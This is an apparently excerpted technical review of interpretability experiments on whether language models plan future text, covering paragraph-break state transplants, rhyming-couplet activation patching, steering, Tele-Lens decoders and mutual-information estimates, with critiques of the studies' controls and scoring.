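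Pochinkov and colleagues argue that agreement between two such different methods is some evidence against a completely spurious result. Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two methods rank the same items, is 0.43 here, so, ignoring ties, the methods agree on which of two paragraphs is easier in about 70% of cases. Both methods use the same states, though, and both will do well on formulaic paragraphs about common subjects. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are an accident of one method, but it doesn't show whether they reflect information about the next paragraph or about the previous ones.

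Embedding models are also biased towards the opening of a text, which adds another distortion. Lee and colleagues found that the size of this bias depends on how a model encodes word positions. They inserted irrelevant text amounting to a fifth of a document and measured the result's similarity to the original. For models with rotary encoding, a common method, the similarity was 0.819 when the insertion was at the start and 0.968 when it was at the end. For models with another method, ALiBi, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999. The bias persisted when they shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't come from people's habit of putting the main point first.

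A baseline that is given the paragraph's first five tokens always gets them right, whereas a transplant supplies at most one token. If the scored text includes the revealed tokens, the comparison favours the baseline, and a method that matches its score by reading the hidden state may recover more about the rest of the paragraph than the baseline does. Lee and colleagues did not test this effect, so its size for the Qwen 3 model is unknown.

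The number of equivalent tokens also can't go much above 20, however far ahead the model has planned, because similarity hardly improves between 20 and 100 revealed tokens. A state that specified an entire paragraph would score about the same as one that specified its first sentence. Ten revealed tokens already score close to the limit on similarity, but the judge placed the resulting text in a related domain only 51% of the time, against 99% for regeneration. The first ten tokens of the crowdfunding paragraph cover little more than "In the meantime, startups and investors are already", which doesn't mention crowdfunding or rules.

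The researchers add that a model may continue a very short text that it would have treated as finished in context. They also limit the share of a paragraph they reveal, which excludes paragraphs shorter than 20 tokens from the ten-token baseline. Unless they removed the same paragraphs from the two readers' scores, the comparison covers different sets of text, and only the readers' scores include headings and single lines.

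### Later work and larger models

There seems to be no published replication of ParaScopes as of October 2026, on Llama 3.2 3B or a larger model. The closest follow-up is an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen, who examined a different study that decoded future content from the last token of a prompt. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A small trained classifier used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict which of four animals the model would choose. For Llama 3 8B, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer.

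A classifier could read the animal from the last token's state, so by the decodability test the model had planned it. Hanna and Ameisen then copied the last token's states at all layers from one such prompt into another whose continuation had featured a different animal. The output switched to the first prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The information the classifier could read therefore had little influence on what the model wrote.

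Unlike a ParaScope, which inserts the state into a blank prompt, this experiment inserted it into a complete request with its own story. The model could still attend to that text, so the inserted state was not its only source of information. The two results are therefore compatible, because a paragraph-break state may be enough to suggest a subject in a blank prompt and still contribute little when the model can also attend to the article itself. Hanna and Ameisen allow that the choice of animal may depend on several positions at once, in which case replacing one would not be enough. But they doubt that the models planned the animal, because the words before it, such as "small, curious", would fit many animals equally well.

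Pochinkov and colleagues list their reliance on one small model as a limitation. Other work suggests that model size matters. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen 3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found more planning, by their stricter definition, in the larger ones. Ma and Rui could decode a coming rhyme from the line boundary more easily in the larger models of all three families they tested. Both studies concern single words that a grammatical rule or a rhyme constrains in advance. A paragraph in an article is under no comparable constraint, so it's uncertain whether a larger model's paragraph-break state would hold more of the paragraph or only a clearer record of its subject.

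## When and where information about the next paragraph appears

The results for Llama 3.2 3B came from the paragraph-break token alone, so they can't show whether the model already held the next paragraph's subject a few words earlier. Pochinkov and colleagues looked into this with three smaller experiments: saving states from the tokens around the break, putting breaks where the text had none, and combining layers from two different runs. All three used the untrained continuation method.

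They ran these experiments on Gemma 2 9B. In the paper, they explain that Gemma, unlike Llama 3, has separate tokens for the full stop and the paragraph break, which allows a finer test. In the forum post, they instead say that the smaller Llama model usually struggled to follow the rule against naming either topic. They don't mention this rule in the paper, and the one request they print there doesn't include it.

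### Transplants from the tokens around the break

Gemma wrote two paragraphs for each of 20 topic pairs, one on each topic. Pochinkov and colleagues saved the hidden states of the paragraph break and of up to ten tokens on either side, then transplanted each token's states separately into a new prompt. They generated 64 continuations from each position and compared them with the original two paragraphs by embedding similarity. In their worked example, the first paragraph is about blockchain and the second is about ancient Mayan architecture.

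| Transplanted token | Example: similarity to blockchain | Example: similarity to architecture | 20 pairs: similarity to second topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.08 |
| The break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |

On average, similarity to the second topic quadruples at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues call this moderate evidence that Gemma is "relatively myopic", meaning that its states mostly concern the paragraph it is writing or about to write.

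The low scores before the break are partly due to the method. The state of a token in the middle of the last sentence about blockchain predicts the next word of that sentence, so the receiving run starts by finishing the sentence. Even if the state also encoded that the next paragraph is about Mayan architecture, the new text would reach that subject late or not at all, and embedding models give most weight to the opening of a text. The scan therefore shows what each state leads the model to write next, but the state may hold more information than that. A trained probe, such as the linear map to SONAR vectors, could be used to search the earlier states for the second paragraph's subject, but Pochinkov and colleagues used only the continuation method here.

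Their argument that Llama had no outline of the whole article relies partly on these experiments, so this weakens it too. The scan tested a different model, and its method would probably miss content meant for later.

The scores after the break are high because the state also reflects the part of the second paragraph already written. By the fifth token of the architecture paragraph, the model has processed four earlier words of it, so the score of 0.65 mixes information about upcoming text and text already written. The break is the only position in the scan where the next word belongs to the second paragraph and the model has not yet written any of it.

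The blockchain scores are harder to interpret. Just before the break, the model has written nearly the whole first paragraph, yet the text generated from the transplant has a similarity to it of only about 0.5. In the forum post, Pochinkov and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the generated text continues from the end of the first paragraph but is compared with that paragraph from its beginning. For the second topic, they compare one opening with another. A score of 0.5 for blockchain before the break and 0.5 for architecture at the break therefore don't indicate equally strong traces of the two topics.

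### What keeping the best of 64 does to a score

Individual continuations varied a lot, so in the layer-mixing experiment Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 and kept the one closest to the reference. They did this to measure the information available in the state. They also generated 64 continuations per position for the token scan, but they don't specify whether the published scores are averages or best matches.

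Keeping only the best of several samples raises the score even if the hidden state carries no information about the upcoming text. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the largest of several random draws is, on average, larger the more draws there are. For normally distributed scores, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap between the highest and lowest draw of 4.50 standard deviations for 50 draws and 5.02 for 100. The best draw's expected lead over the average is half that gap, so the best of 64 should be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

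The 2024 study by Pochinkov and colleagues provides numbers for a rough estimate. Text from the neutral prompt without a transplant had a mean similarity of 1 − 0.973 = 0.027 to the original paragraph, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Choosing the best of 64 such texts would give about

$$0.027 + 2.3 \times 0.06 \approx 0.17$$

which is higher than the 0.12 that the scan found before the break. The estimate is crude, because the standard deviation comes from texts compared with many different originals and similarity scores need not follow a normal distribution. If the scan's scores are best matches, though, 0.12 is no more than chance would produce. If they are averages, 0.12 is slightly above the floor of 0.03, perhaps only because two explanatory paragraphs by the same model share some style and vocabulary.

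Selection has a larger effect where a transplant sometimes works. Suppose that only one continuation in twenty from the paragraph break is about architecture. The probability that at least one of 64 is about architecture is then

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

A best-of-64 score would be almost the same for this state as for one that produces text about architecture every time. Choosing the best sample also requires the target paragraph, which someone trying to read an unknown state wouldn't have.

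The necessary control is a neutral prompt with no transplant, given the same 64 attempts and scored the same way. Li and colleagues' test of Patchscopes showed why the number of attempts must match. A second control would transplant the paragraph-break state from another topic pair and again keep the best of 64 continuations. The simplest fix is to report how many of the 64 continuations are about the right subject, which would also distinguish a rare success from a reliable one.

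### Breaks in the wrong place

At the true break, the first paragraph has just ended and a double newline follows, so the scan doesn't show which of these matters. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore placed a double newline at each position within ten tokens of the true break, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and transplanted the states of this artificial break. The paper describes this as replacing a token and the forum post as inserting one, but the two are equivalent because the state depends only on the preceding text and the break.

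When a paragraph break interrupts a sentence, the model might return to that sentence, or it might treat the first paragraph as finished and start the next one. Similarity to the original second paragraph was highest, at 0.62 (± 0.14), when the break was at its true position. It was 0.45 (± 0.12) when the break came five tokens earlier and 0.31 (± 0.13) when it came five tokens later.

The most informative figure is the 0.45 for the second topic after an artificial break was inserted among the ordinary tokens before the real one. Those tokens averaged only 0.12. The preceding text is the same in both cases, so the model must have brought the topic into the state while processing the break. The most likely source is the user's request, which is still in the context. The break would then lead the model to retrieve the next item requested.

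Punctuation marks are known to gather information in this way. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes patching experiments on short stories about what several characters like and dislike. Patching the phrases before the commas, but not the commas themselves, reduced the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers by 38%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. Full stops had more influence relative to the preceding phrase when more irrelevant text followed. Patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase with no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 irrelevant tokens. These punctuation marks held information about text the model had already read, much as a paragraph break does when it holds a topic from the request.

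The request would be equally useful after a break anywhere in the first paragraph, so it doesn't explain the drop from 0.62 to 0.45. The model may sometimes return to blockchain because the break left a sentence unfinished. The low score for a break after the fifth token of the second paragraph could have a similar cause. The request doesn't mention a third topic, so the model may have treated the answer as complete or looked for something else to write.

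These explanations go further than the data can support. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.18 across tokens, slightly more than the 0.17 difference between the true break and the one five tokens earlier, so which word the break replaced mattered about as much as how far the break was from its true position. In the forum post, Pochinkov and colleagues say that the outcome in any single text depends heavily on the token, and acknowledge that the averages may reflect a quirk of the similarity measure.

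The two experiments are also inconsistent. Putting a double newline where there already is one changes nothing, so the score at the true position should match the 0.48 from the token scan, but it is 0.62. The 2024 study transplanted the same kind of state in the same model and found an average similarity of 0.79 (a distance of 0.214). The rule against naming the topics could explain part of the drop from 0.79, since paragraphs that avoid naming their subject are harder to match, but it can't explain the difference between 0.48 and 0.62 if both experiments used the same texts.

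The conclusion depends on which of those two scores is used. A break five tokens early is clearly less effective than the true one if the true one scores 0.62, but almost as effective if it scores 0.48, in which case the double newline alone would account for nearly the whole result. The comparison with ordinary tokens is safer, because the gap between 0.45 and 0.12 is more than twice the 0.14 difference between the two scores.

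Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a double newline can cause the model to plan the next paragraph in certain cases, but not generally. A further test could put a comma or a full stop in the same places to check whether other punctuation also makes the second topic appear. Another could block attention from the artificial break to the request. If the similarity then fell to the level of the ordinary tokens, the request would be the source of the information about the second topic.

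### A plan made at the break, or the first token to carry the topic

Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the scan differently in the paper and the forum post. In the paper, they write that the model typically creates or refines its plan exactly when it processes the double newline, which they call a "just-in-time" way of making plans. In the post, they describe the double newline as simply the first of many tokens that contain information about the new paragraph, with later tokens holding as much or more.

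Both descriptions place the first appearance of the topic at the paragraph break, but they differ on what the break contributes. If the model makes a plan there, later tokens should depend on that plan, and damaging the break's hidden state should make the paragraph worse. If the break is only the first token to carry the topic, later tokens can each get it from the request or from the words already written, so damaging the break's state should have little effect.

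The continuation method can't distinguish between the two readings, because it always brings out whatever the model would write next. The break is the first position where the next text is about architecture, so a jump would appear there under either reading. The rise from 0.48 to 0.65 after the break doesn't necessarily favour the weaker reading, because those later tokens can draw on the words already written.

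The reverse transplant, into the original run, could settle the question. It would replace the break's states with those from a text about to turn to volcanoes, to see whether the model still writes about Mayan architecture. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on the last token of a story prompt, and the new state rarely changed the outcome. A line break in verse may behave differently, since Ma and Rui found that one of their models relied on it for the coming rhyme. For paragraphs, the weaker reading requires fewer assumptions and fits the artificial-break result equally well, because the model can look up a topic in the request without settling anything else about the paragraph.

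### Mixing the layers of two runs

The scan concerns which token carries the topic. Pochinkov and colleagues used the third experiment to find out which layers of the paragraph-break token matter. They asked for about 50 words on cleaning the house and then 50 words on another subject, which was polycystic kidney disease in run A and monster trucks in run B. They saved the states of the break from both runs and combined them at a boundary layer $K$:

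$$\tilde{h}^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_A^{(\ell)} & \text{for } \ell \le K \\ h_B^{(\ell)} & \text{for } \ell > K \end{cases}$$

They put the combined states into a neutral prompt and compared the new text with a reference paragraph on each subject. Then they moved the boundary through Gemma's 42 layers and repeated the procedure with the two runs swapped. If the new text switches from trucks to kidneys as the boundary passes a certain layer, it depends on the state at that layer.

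Layers up to 25 shifted the similarity by less than 0.05, while layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, shifting it by 0.15 to 0.25. The final layer added about 0.1, which Pochinkov and colleagues attribute to the first generated token. The range of 0.15 to 0.25 is presumably for layers 25 to 35 combined, since ten separate shifts of that size would total at least 1.5, more than the difference between unrelated and identical texts. If so, the final layer accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of the total shift, a large share for a single word. The request in the paper doesn't forbid naming the subject, so the word might well have been "Monster" or the beginning of "Polycystic".

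Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the states 60–80% of the way through the model are the most relevant to planning. The best layer for reading later tokens in GPT-J was somewhat earlier, halfway through the model. But their experiment shows which layers of the break the new tokens draw on, which may not be the layers where the model works out the topic. The state at layer 30 includes everything the first 29 layers added, so the model could retrieve "monster trucks" at layer 15 even if the new tokens use it only from layer 25 on. Or the states of the two runs could be nearly identical until layer 25 because the model has not yet added the topic. Measuring how much the two saved states differ at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

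Scoring only the best of many samples can hide the effect of the lower layers. Suppose that exchanging the first 25 layers changed the subject in 30 of the 64 continuations. The best of the other 34 would still match the original subject's reference about as well as before, so the score would hardly move. The finding that the lower layers matter little is therefore partly due to the scoring, and counting the continuations on each subject would be more sensitive. Pochinkov and colleagues also give the number of continuations per configuration as 100 in one passage and 64 in the next. The forum post mentions only 64.

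These results come from one pair of subjects, chosen to be as different as possible. In the post, Pochinkov and colleagues say that they need to test more pairs. Repeating the experiment on the 20 pairs they already had from the token scan would show whether the same layers matter for other subjects.

Their trained reader offers some independent support, though for Llama 3.2 3B. When they tuned the linear map to SONAR vectors, using only the upper layers, 16 to 27, worked about as well as using all of them, or slightly better. The map receives what each layer adds, not the running sum, so leaving out the lower layers removes their contributions. Either the upper layers add most of the readable information about the next paragraph, or they repeat what the lower layers have added.

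The map's weights are weaker evidence of how the information gets there. The map gives attention outputs only slightly more weight than feed-forward outputs, though one might expect a larger difference if attention fetches the topic from the request. The average norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 3.56 for attention and 3.39 for feed-forward steps, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

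## Rhyming couplets: moving the state at a line break to change a later rhyme

The paragraph experiments moved hidden states into nearly empty prompts, so they can't show whether a model uses the state at a break when the rest of the text is still in its context, as it is in normal writing. Rhyming couplets can test this because the second line has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first. The experimenter knows in advance which word to watch and can check the rhyme in a pronouncing dictionary.

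Interest in couplets comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an auxiliary model that breaks Haiku's computation into 30 million features, each ideally active for a single concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline before the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word, while the same intervention at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended on the injected word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and because Haiku is a closed model, no one outside Anthropic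 can repeat the experiment on it.

### Five pairs of first lines

Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from the Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) families. They used five pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first line ends with "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear", and the second line begins "and hoped that". They transplanted a hidden state from the run on the "fear" prompt to the same position in the run on the "fright" prompt, and the model then completed the second line. The transplant succeeded if the line ended in a rhyme for "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear".

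The other pairs are doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so the swap changes the sound of the line much more than its subject.

Ma and Rui replaced the state at either the rhyme word or the newline, one layer at a time. For each layer and position, they sampled the second line 20 times per pair, or 100 times in all. They also tried replacing the state at all layers at once.

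This is a cleaner test than the paragraph experiments because the words "and hoped that" follow the newline. The transplanted state is therefore never at the last position, so the model doesn't predict the next token directly from it. The state can affect the text only through attention, and in the printed examples the rhyme comes three to six words after the model starts writing.

### One model that uses the newline

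With every layer replaced at once, the share of second lines that rhymed with the transplanted version was:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
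| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the rhyme word are unsurprising, since replacing all its states is close to editing the word itself. At the newline, the replacement has an effect only in Gemma 3 27B. The 7% for three of the Qwen3 models is probably a background rate of accidental rhymes, because it also appears in the 0.6B model, where changing the rhyme word had no effect.

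Single-layer transplants give similar results. In Gemma 3 27B, the newline's effect peaks at 63%, at layer 33 of 62. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because it treats the five pairs as the independent units, and their individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. In every other model, the upper end of the newline's interval was 21% or less. Picking the best of 62 layers biases the peak upward, but the all-layer figure of 67% involves no such choice. Five pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the gap between this model and the other thirteen is far too large for sampling error to explain.

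Ma and Rui tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect by inserting a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Almost no lines then took the new rhyme. They describe these controls only for the rhyme word, in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, and not for the newline. But a random disturbance there would be very unlikely to make two in three lines rhyme with one particular word.

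They also repeated the experiment by adding a steering vector to the state instead of replacing the state. The vector is the average difference between the states of many lines with one rhyme and many lines with another. Adding it at the newline between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma 3 27B produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, adding it at the newline had no effect, but adding it at the rhyme word worked.

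### The handoff near layer 30

In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, replacing the rhyme word's state works well for changing the later rhyme. This stops working around layer 30, where replacing the newline's state begins to work. Ma and Rui call this shift across layers a handoff.

Up to about layer 28, the hidden state at the rhyme word holds the information that the line ended on "fright". If the experimenter replaces it with the state for "fear", every later token that attends to this position gets "fear". Changing the newline's state this early has no lasting effect, because attention soon brings in "fright" from the rhyme word. The newline picks up the rhyme in layers 28 to 30. Above layer 30, the words of the second line take the rhyme from the newline, so changing the newline's state changes the rhyme, while changing the rhyme word's state no longer does.

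Ma and Rui traced the copying to a few attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step that each weight earlier positions in their own way. At the newline, three heads in layers 28 and 30 put between 95% and 99% of their attention on the rhyme word. Replacing the output of any single head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

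A stricter version isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the newline. Ma and Rui first ran the receiving prompt with only the rhyme word's state replaced and recorded what each head wrote at the newline. Then they reran the unmodified prompt, substituting only those recorded outputs. With five heads, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, which is 90% of the rate they got by replacing the newline's whole state at its best layer. No lines took the new rhyme when they used randomly chosen heads or the feed-forward steps instead. Adding more heads lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen. Ma and Rui acknowledge that, with so few prompt pairs, the exact share that the five heads account for is uncertain.

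Gemma 3 27B normally takes the rhyme from the newline, but it can evidently get it from the rhyme word if it can't attend to the newline. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to chosen tokens in this model. It still completed the couplets well when they blocked only the rhyme word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both. The 67% in the table is therefore more impressive, because "fright" was still in the context during those runs, with its states intact.

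### Models that return to the rhyme word

All the other models Ma and Rui tested keep taking the rhyme from the rhyme word. They describe the rhyme word's effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B as high at every layer, which means these models don't hand the rhyme off to the line break. The description can't be literally true of the last layer, since no attention step follows it.

Hanna and Ameisen traced which internal features led Qwen3 models to each rhyming word, and found a mechanism that would explain this. The larger models begin the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", then become active in the second line and lead to the rhyming word. A model that looks up the rhyme this late does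 not need to store it at the newline.

Yet Ma and Rui's trained classifiers could decode the rhyme from the newline's state in the largest models of all three families. In Llama 3.1 70B, transplanting that state changed the rhyme in 2% of lines. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may accumulate information from the rhyme word that nothing later uses. By the standard *ParaScopes* applies to paragraphs, Llama would count as having planned the rhyme at the newline, even though the newline's state has almost no influence on the line it writes.

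Size doesn't explain which models use the newline. Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word could change the rhyme in all of them, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't use the newline. Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge the comma and newline into one token while Gemma 3 keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate and show no effect. Ma and Rui leave open why the 27B model differs.

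The paragraph-break scan that found the next topic appearing at the double newline also used Gemma 2 9B. The two results don't establish that Gemma models generally use line breaks to hold what comes next, because a rhyme is a narrow constraint that the model has just read, and no one has run the matching experiment on paragraphs.

Very small models seem not to use the newline's state to choose a later rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line. The test transplanted the newline's states at all layers, then had the model write the fourth line from scratch. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without a transplant, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two newline states were measurably different, so the state did depend on which word ended the line. Gemma 2 2B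 rhymed in only about 30% of lines without intervention, which left fewer rhymes to change, but the test could have detected a change in 1.4% of lines. The test would be stronger with a matching transplant at the rhyme word, to show that the rhyme can change at all in this setup.

Jacopin's newline was the last token of the prompt, so the transplanted state did determine the next token. The new line opened 33 times with the word that had ended the third line of the original run, compared with 4 times without a transplant. He got a much stronger effect by adding a feature for a chosen word at the newline of the same model, using an open tool similar to Anthropic's. The line opened with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six places later did not follow the injected word.

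### A matched text and an empty one

Moving a hidden state from one couplet into another tests something different from moving the same state into a neutral prompt. The receiving couplet already provides the verse form, subject, grammar and first words of the line, so the state only has to provide the rhyme. If the prompt is just a double newline, the state has to provide everything, and the model fills any gaps with the text it tends to produce by default.

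The couplet design also leaves fewer explanations when moving the state changes the rhyme. Jacopin points out that if the two texts were unrelated, a new rhyme might show only that the receiving run had picked up the other poem's context. Matched texts differ by one word, so the states can differ only through that word's effects. The neutral-prompt experiments don't use matched texts, so they need extra baselines.

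On the other hand, with matched text, attention can still reach the old rhyme word in the receiving couplet. A successful transplant at the newline therefore shows that the model uses the state at that position in preference to other information it has. A transplant into a neutral prompt can't show this because the prompt contains no competing information.

Success in one kind of test therefore doesn't predict success in the other. The newline state of Llama 3.1 70B might well produce a suitable rhyme in a receiving prompt with no first line to attend to, since a classifier can read the rhyme from it. The newline state of Gemma 3 27B might produce nothing recognisable after a bare newline, because without a first line there is no couplet to complete. Ma and Rui report no transplant into a neutral prompt, so it is unknown whether the rhyme would carry over to one. The nearest thing to a couplet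 test in prose is Hanna and Ameisen's transplants between story prompts, which were also mostly negative, as the animal rarely changed.

A similar test for paragraphs would move the hidden state at the paragraph break between two requests that differ only in one detail of the second paragraph. For example, one request could ask for a second paragraph about lighthouse keepers and the other for one about lighthouse lamps.

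### A sound, a word and the words before it

Ma and Rui count any line that ends in the right sound as a success. A transplant from the "fear" prompt succeeds with "appear", and would also succeed with "near" or "year". The newline state might hold only the fact that the last line ended on "fear", which the model has already read. The model could then work out a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. The result shows that a state influences a word several tokens later, but it doesn't show that the model had already chosen that word.

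Maar and colleagues tested the choice of word more directly by steering towards "night" or "light". The two words rhyme, so a vector that separates them can't work by changing the rhyme. They built the vectors at the newline from a handful of couplets whose first lines strongly suggested one of the words, and applied them to a line ending in "tight". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering towards a rhyme family had. These figures are rough because they come from one prompt. Maar and colleagues suspect that larger models settle on specific words more often, which would fit the "rabbit" and "green" results in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Injecting a strong feature for "green" can also impose a word the model would never have planned, so the stronger evidence that Haiku plans specific words is that the "rabbit"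 feature was active before any intervention.

If a model has settled on an ending, the words before it should lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found this in Haiku, where the "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like" earlier in the line, and suppressing them changed the phrasing to suit "habit". For open models, the evidence conflicts. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the first line, and had the models fill in the ending. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words led up to the rhyme. When the lines had been written under steering, the models chose words from the new rhyme family at a similar rate.

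Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same preparation in Qwen3 and found little. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for a new one. In the 8B and 14B models, the new rhyme appeared in about 40% of lines, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the 14B model. But the models' wording before the new rhyme did little to set it up. With the steering still on, they produced the new rhyme about as often after their original wording as after the wording they had written under steering.

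Maar and colleagues compare the right rhyme family with other families, so a slight preference in the wording is enough to pass their test. Hanna and Ameisen compare two versions of the line while the steering is still pushing towards the new rhyme, so the steering could hide a small contribution from the wording. Together, the two tests suggest that open models may favour a rhyme as they write, although most of the line would fit many endings.

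A couplet's rhyme also falls at a known place, the end of the second line, so a single stored sound can affect a word about eight tokens after the newline without the state holding any of the words in between. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's classifiers did no better eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies. How far ahead a state can affect a rhyme is therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary text it carries.

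## Estimates of the horizon that use no transplant

Researchers have also used methods that move no hidden state to estimate how far ahead models encode text. They have trained small networks to predict later tokens, measured the statistical dependence between earlier and later states, and changed how a model learns. The resulting numbers are in different units from the transplant results, so the two can't be compared directly.

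### Exact tokens in reasoning traces

Ma and Rui's classifiers failed on ordinary prose at eight tokens ahead, which is also the limit of a test on chains of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before its answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used 12 tasks, from commonsense questions to puzzles such as Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They tested Qwen3 32B as released and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. They treat the second model as an upper bound because its reasoning on these tasks is shorter and more direct.

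Their reader, Tele-Lens, is a small trained network that predicts the token $\delta$ places after the one whose state it receives:

$$\hat{y}_{t+\delta} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{GeLU}\big((h_t + e_\delta)A\big)\,B\,L\big)$$

The trained vector $e_\delta$ sets which distance the network predicts, from 1 to 8. Matrix $A$ compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a non-linear function, and $B$ expands the result to the state's original size. $L$ is the model's own output step, which stays frozen. Like the linear readers in Future Lens, Tele-Lens isn't given the tokens between the current position and the predicted one. A prediction counts as correct if the real token is among the five most probable.

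With the last-layer states of the 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens, though only the second goes beyond ordinary next-token prediction. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, especially on knowledge questions. It declined similarly for Qwen3 32B but was much lower on all tasks. The last layer may also be a poor choice, since Pal and colleagues predicted later tokens best from GPT-J's middle layers when they used a learned prompt.

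Parity and Cycle were the regular exceptions. In Cycle, the model must decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. The 7B model does this by listing the links in numbered lines, each starting with the point that ended the previous line. A reader that has learned this format can predict many of the next eight tokens without any sign that the model has worked out the route. The advantage was much smaller for Qwen3 32B, although it solves Cycle about as well. Its traces are far longer (an average of 11,951 characters for Cycle, against 972 for the 7B model), and its printed Parity solution recounts the digits several times. The long horizon on these tasks therefore seems to come mostly from the predictable wording of the trace.

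Xu and colleagues also trained Tele-Lens to predict the final answer. On Parity, the 7B model's states gave the right answer a probability of 0.49 to 0.51, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability rose to 0.97. Qwen3 32B followed the same pattern. Without reasoning, it scored 46.8% on Parity, so it had no early answer to store.

On commonsense questions, by contrast, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of a reasoning trace, though traces averaged 2,090 characters in Qwen3 32B. On almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression from the question rather than the result of a planned argument.

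A third target, the length of the whole trace, shows how information about the input can be mistaken for information about the future. Tele-Lens predicted the length well on Parity, where the trace grows with the number of digits in the question, but failed on Cycle, where the length depends on the path the model has yet to follow.

Tele-Lens gives a separate score for each distance at thousands of positions, whereas a transplant produces one text in which every later token depends on the ones before it. But a transplant can succeed with different wording, while Tele-Lens must predict the exact token at each position. A transplant also shows that the model itself can use the state, not just that an outside network can be trained to read it.

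### Shared information between a prompt and later decisions

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the model's processing of a prompt has in common with each later *decision state*, the last-layer state from which the model picks a token. They did this without specifying target words.

Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

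$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)\,p(b)$ and the result is zero. If $A$ always determines which of four equally likely values $B$ will take, the result is 2 bits.

Estimating mutual information from the raw states is impractical, because the states of one short prompt contain about 135,000 numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders to replace the prompt's states, taken together across every position and every layer but the last, with one of 256 codes, and each decision state with one of 64. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. The codes lose much of the information in the states, since 256 codes can convey at most 8 bits. As a check, they built artificial pairs of states with known mutual information, and the estimates from the codes ranked the pairs correctly.

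They divided each value by the largest value in the same experiment, so their curves show relative change. They caution against reading any single value as a measure of planning.

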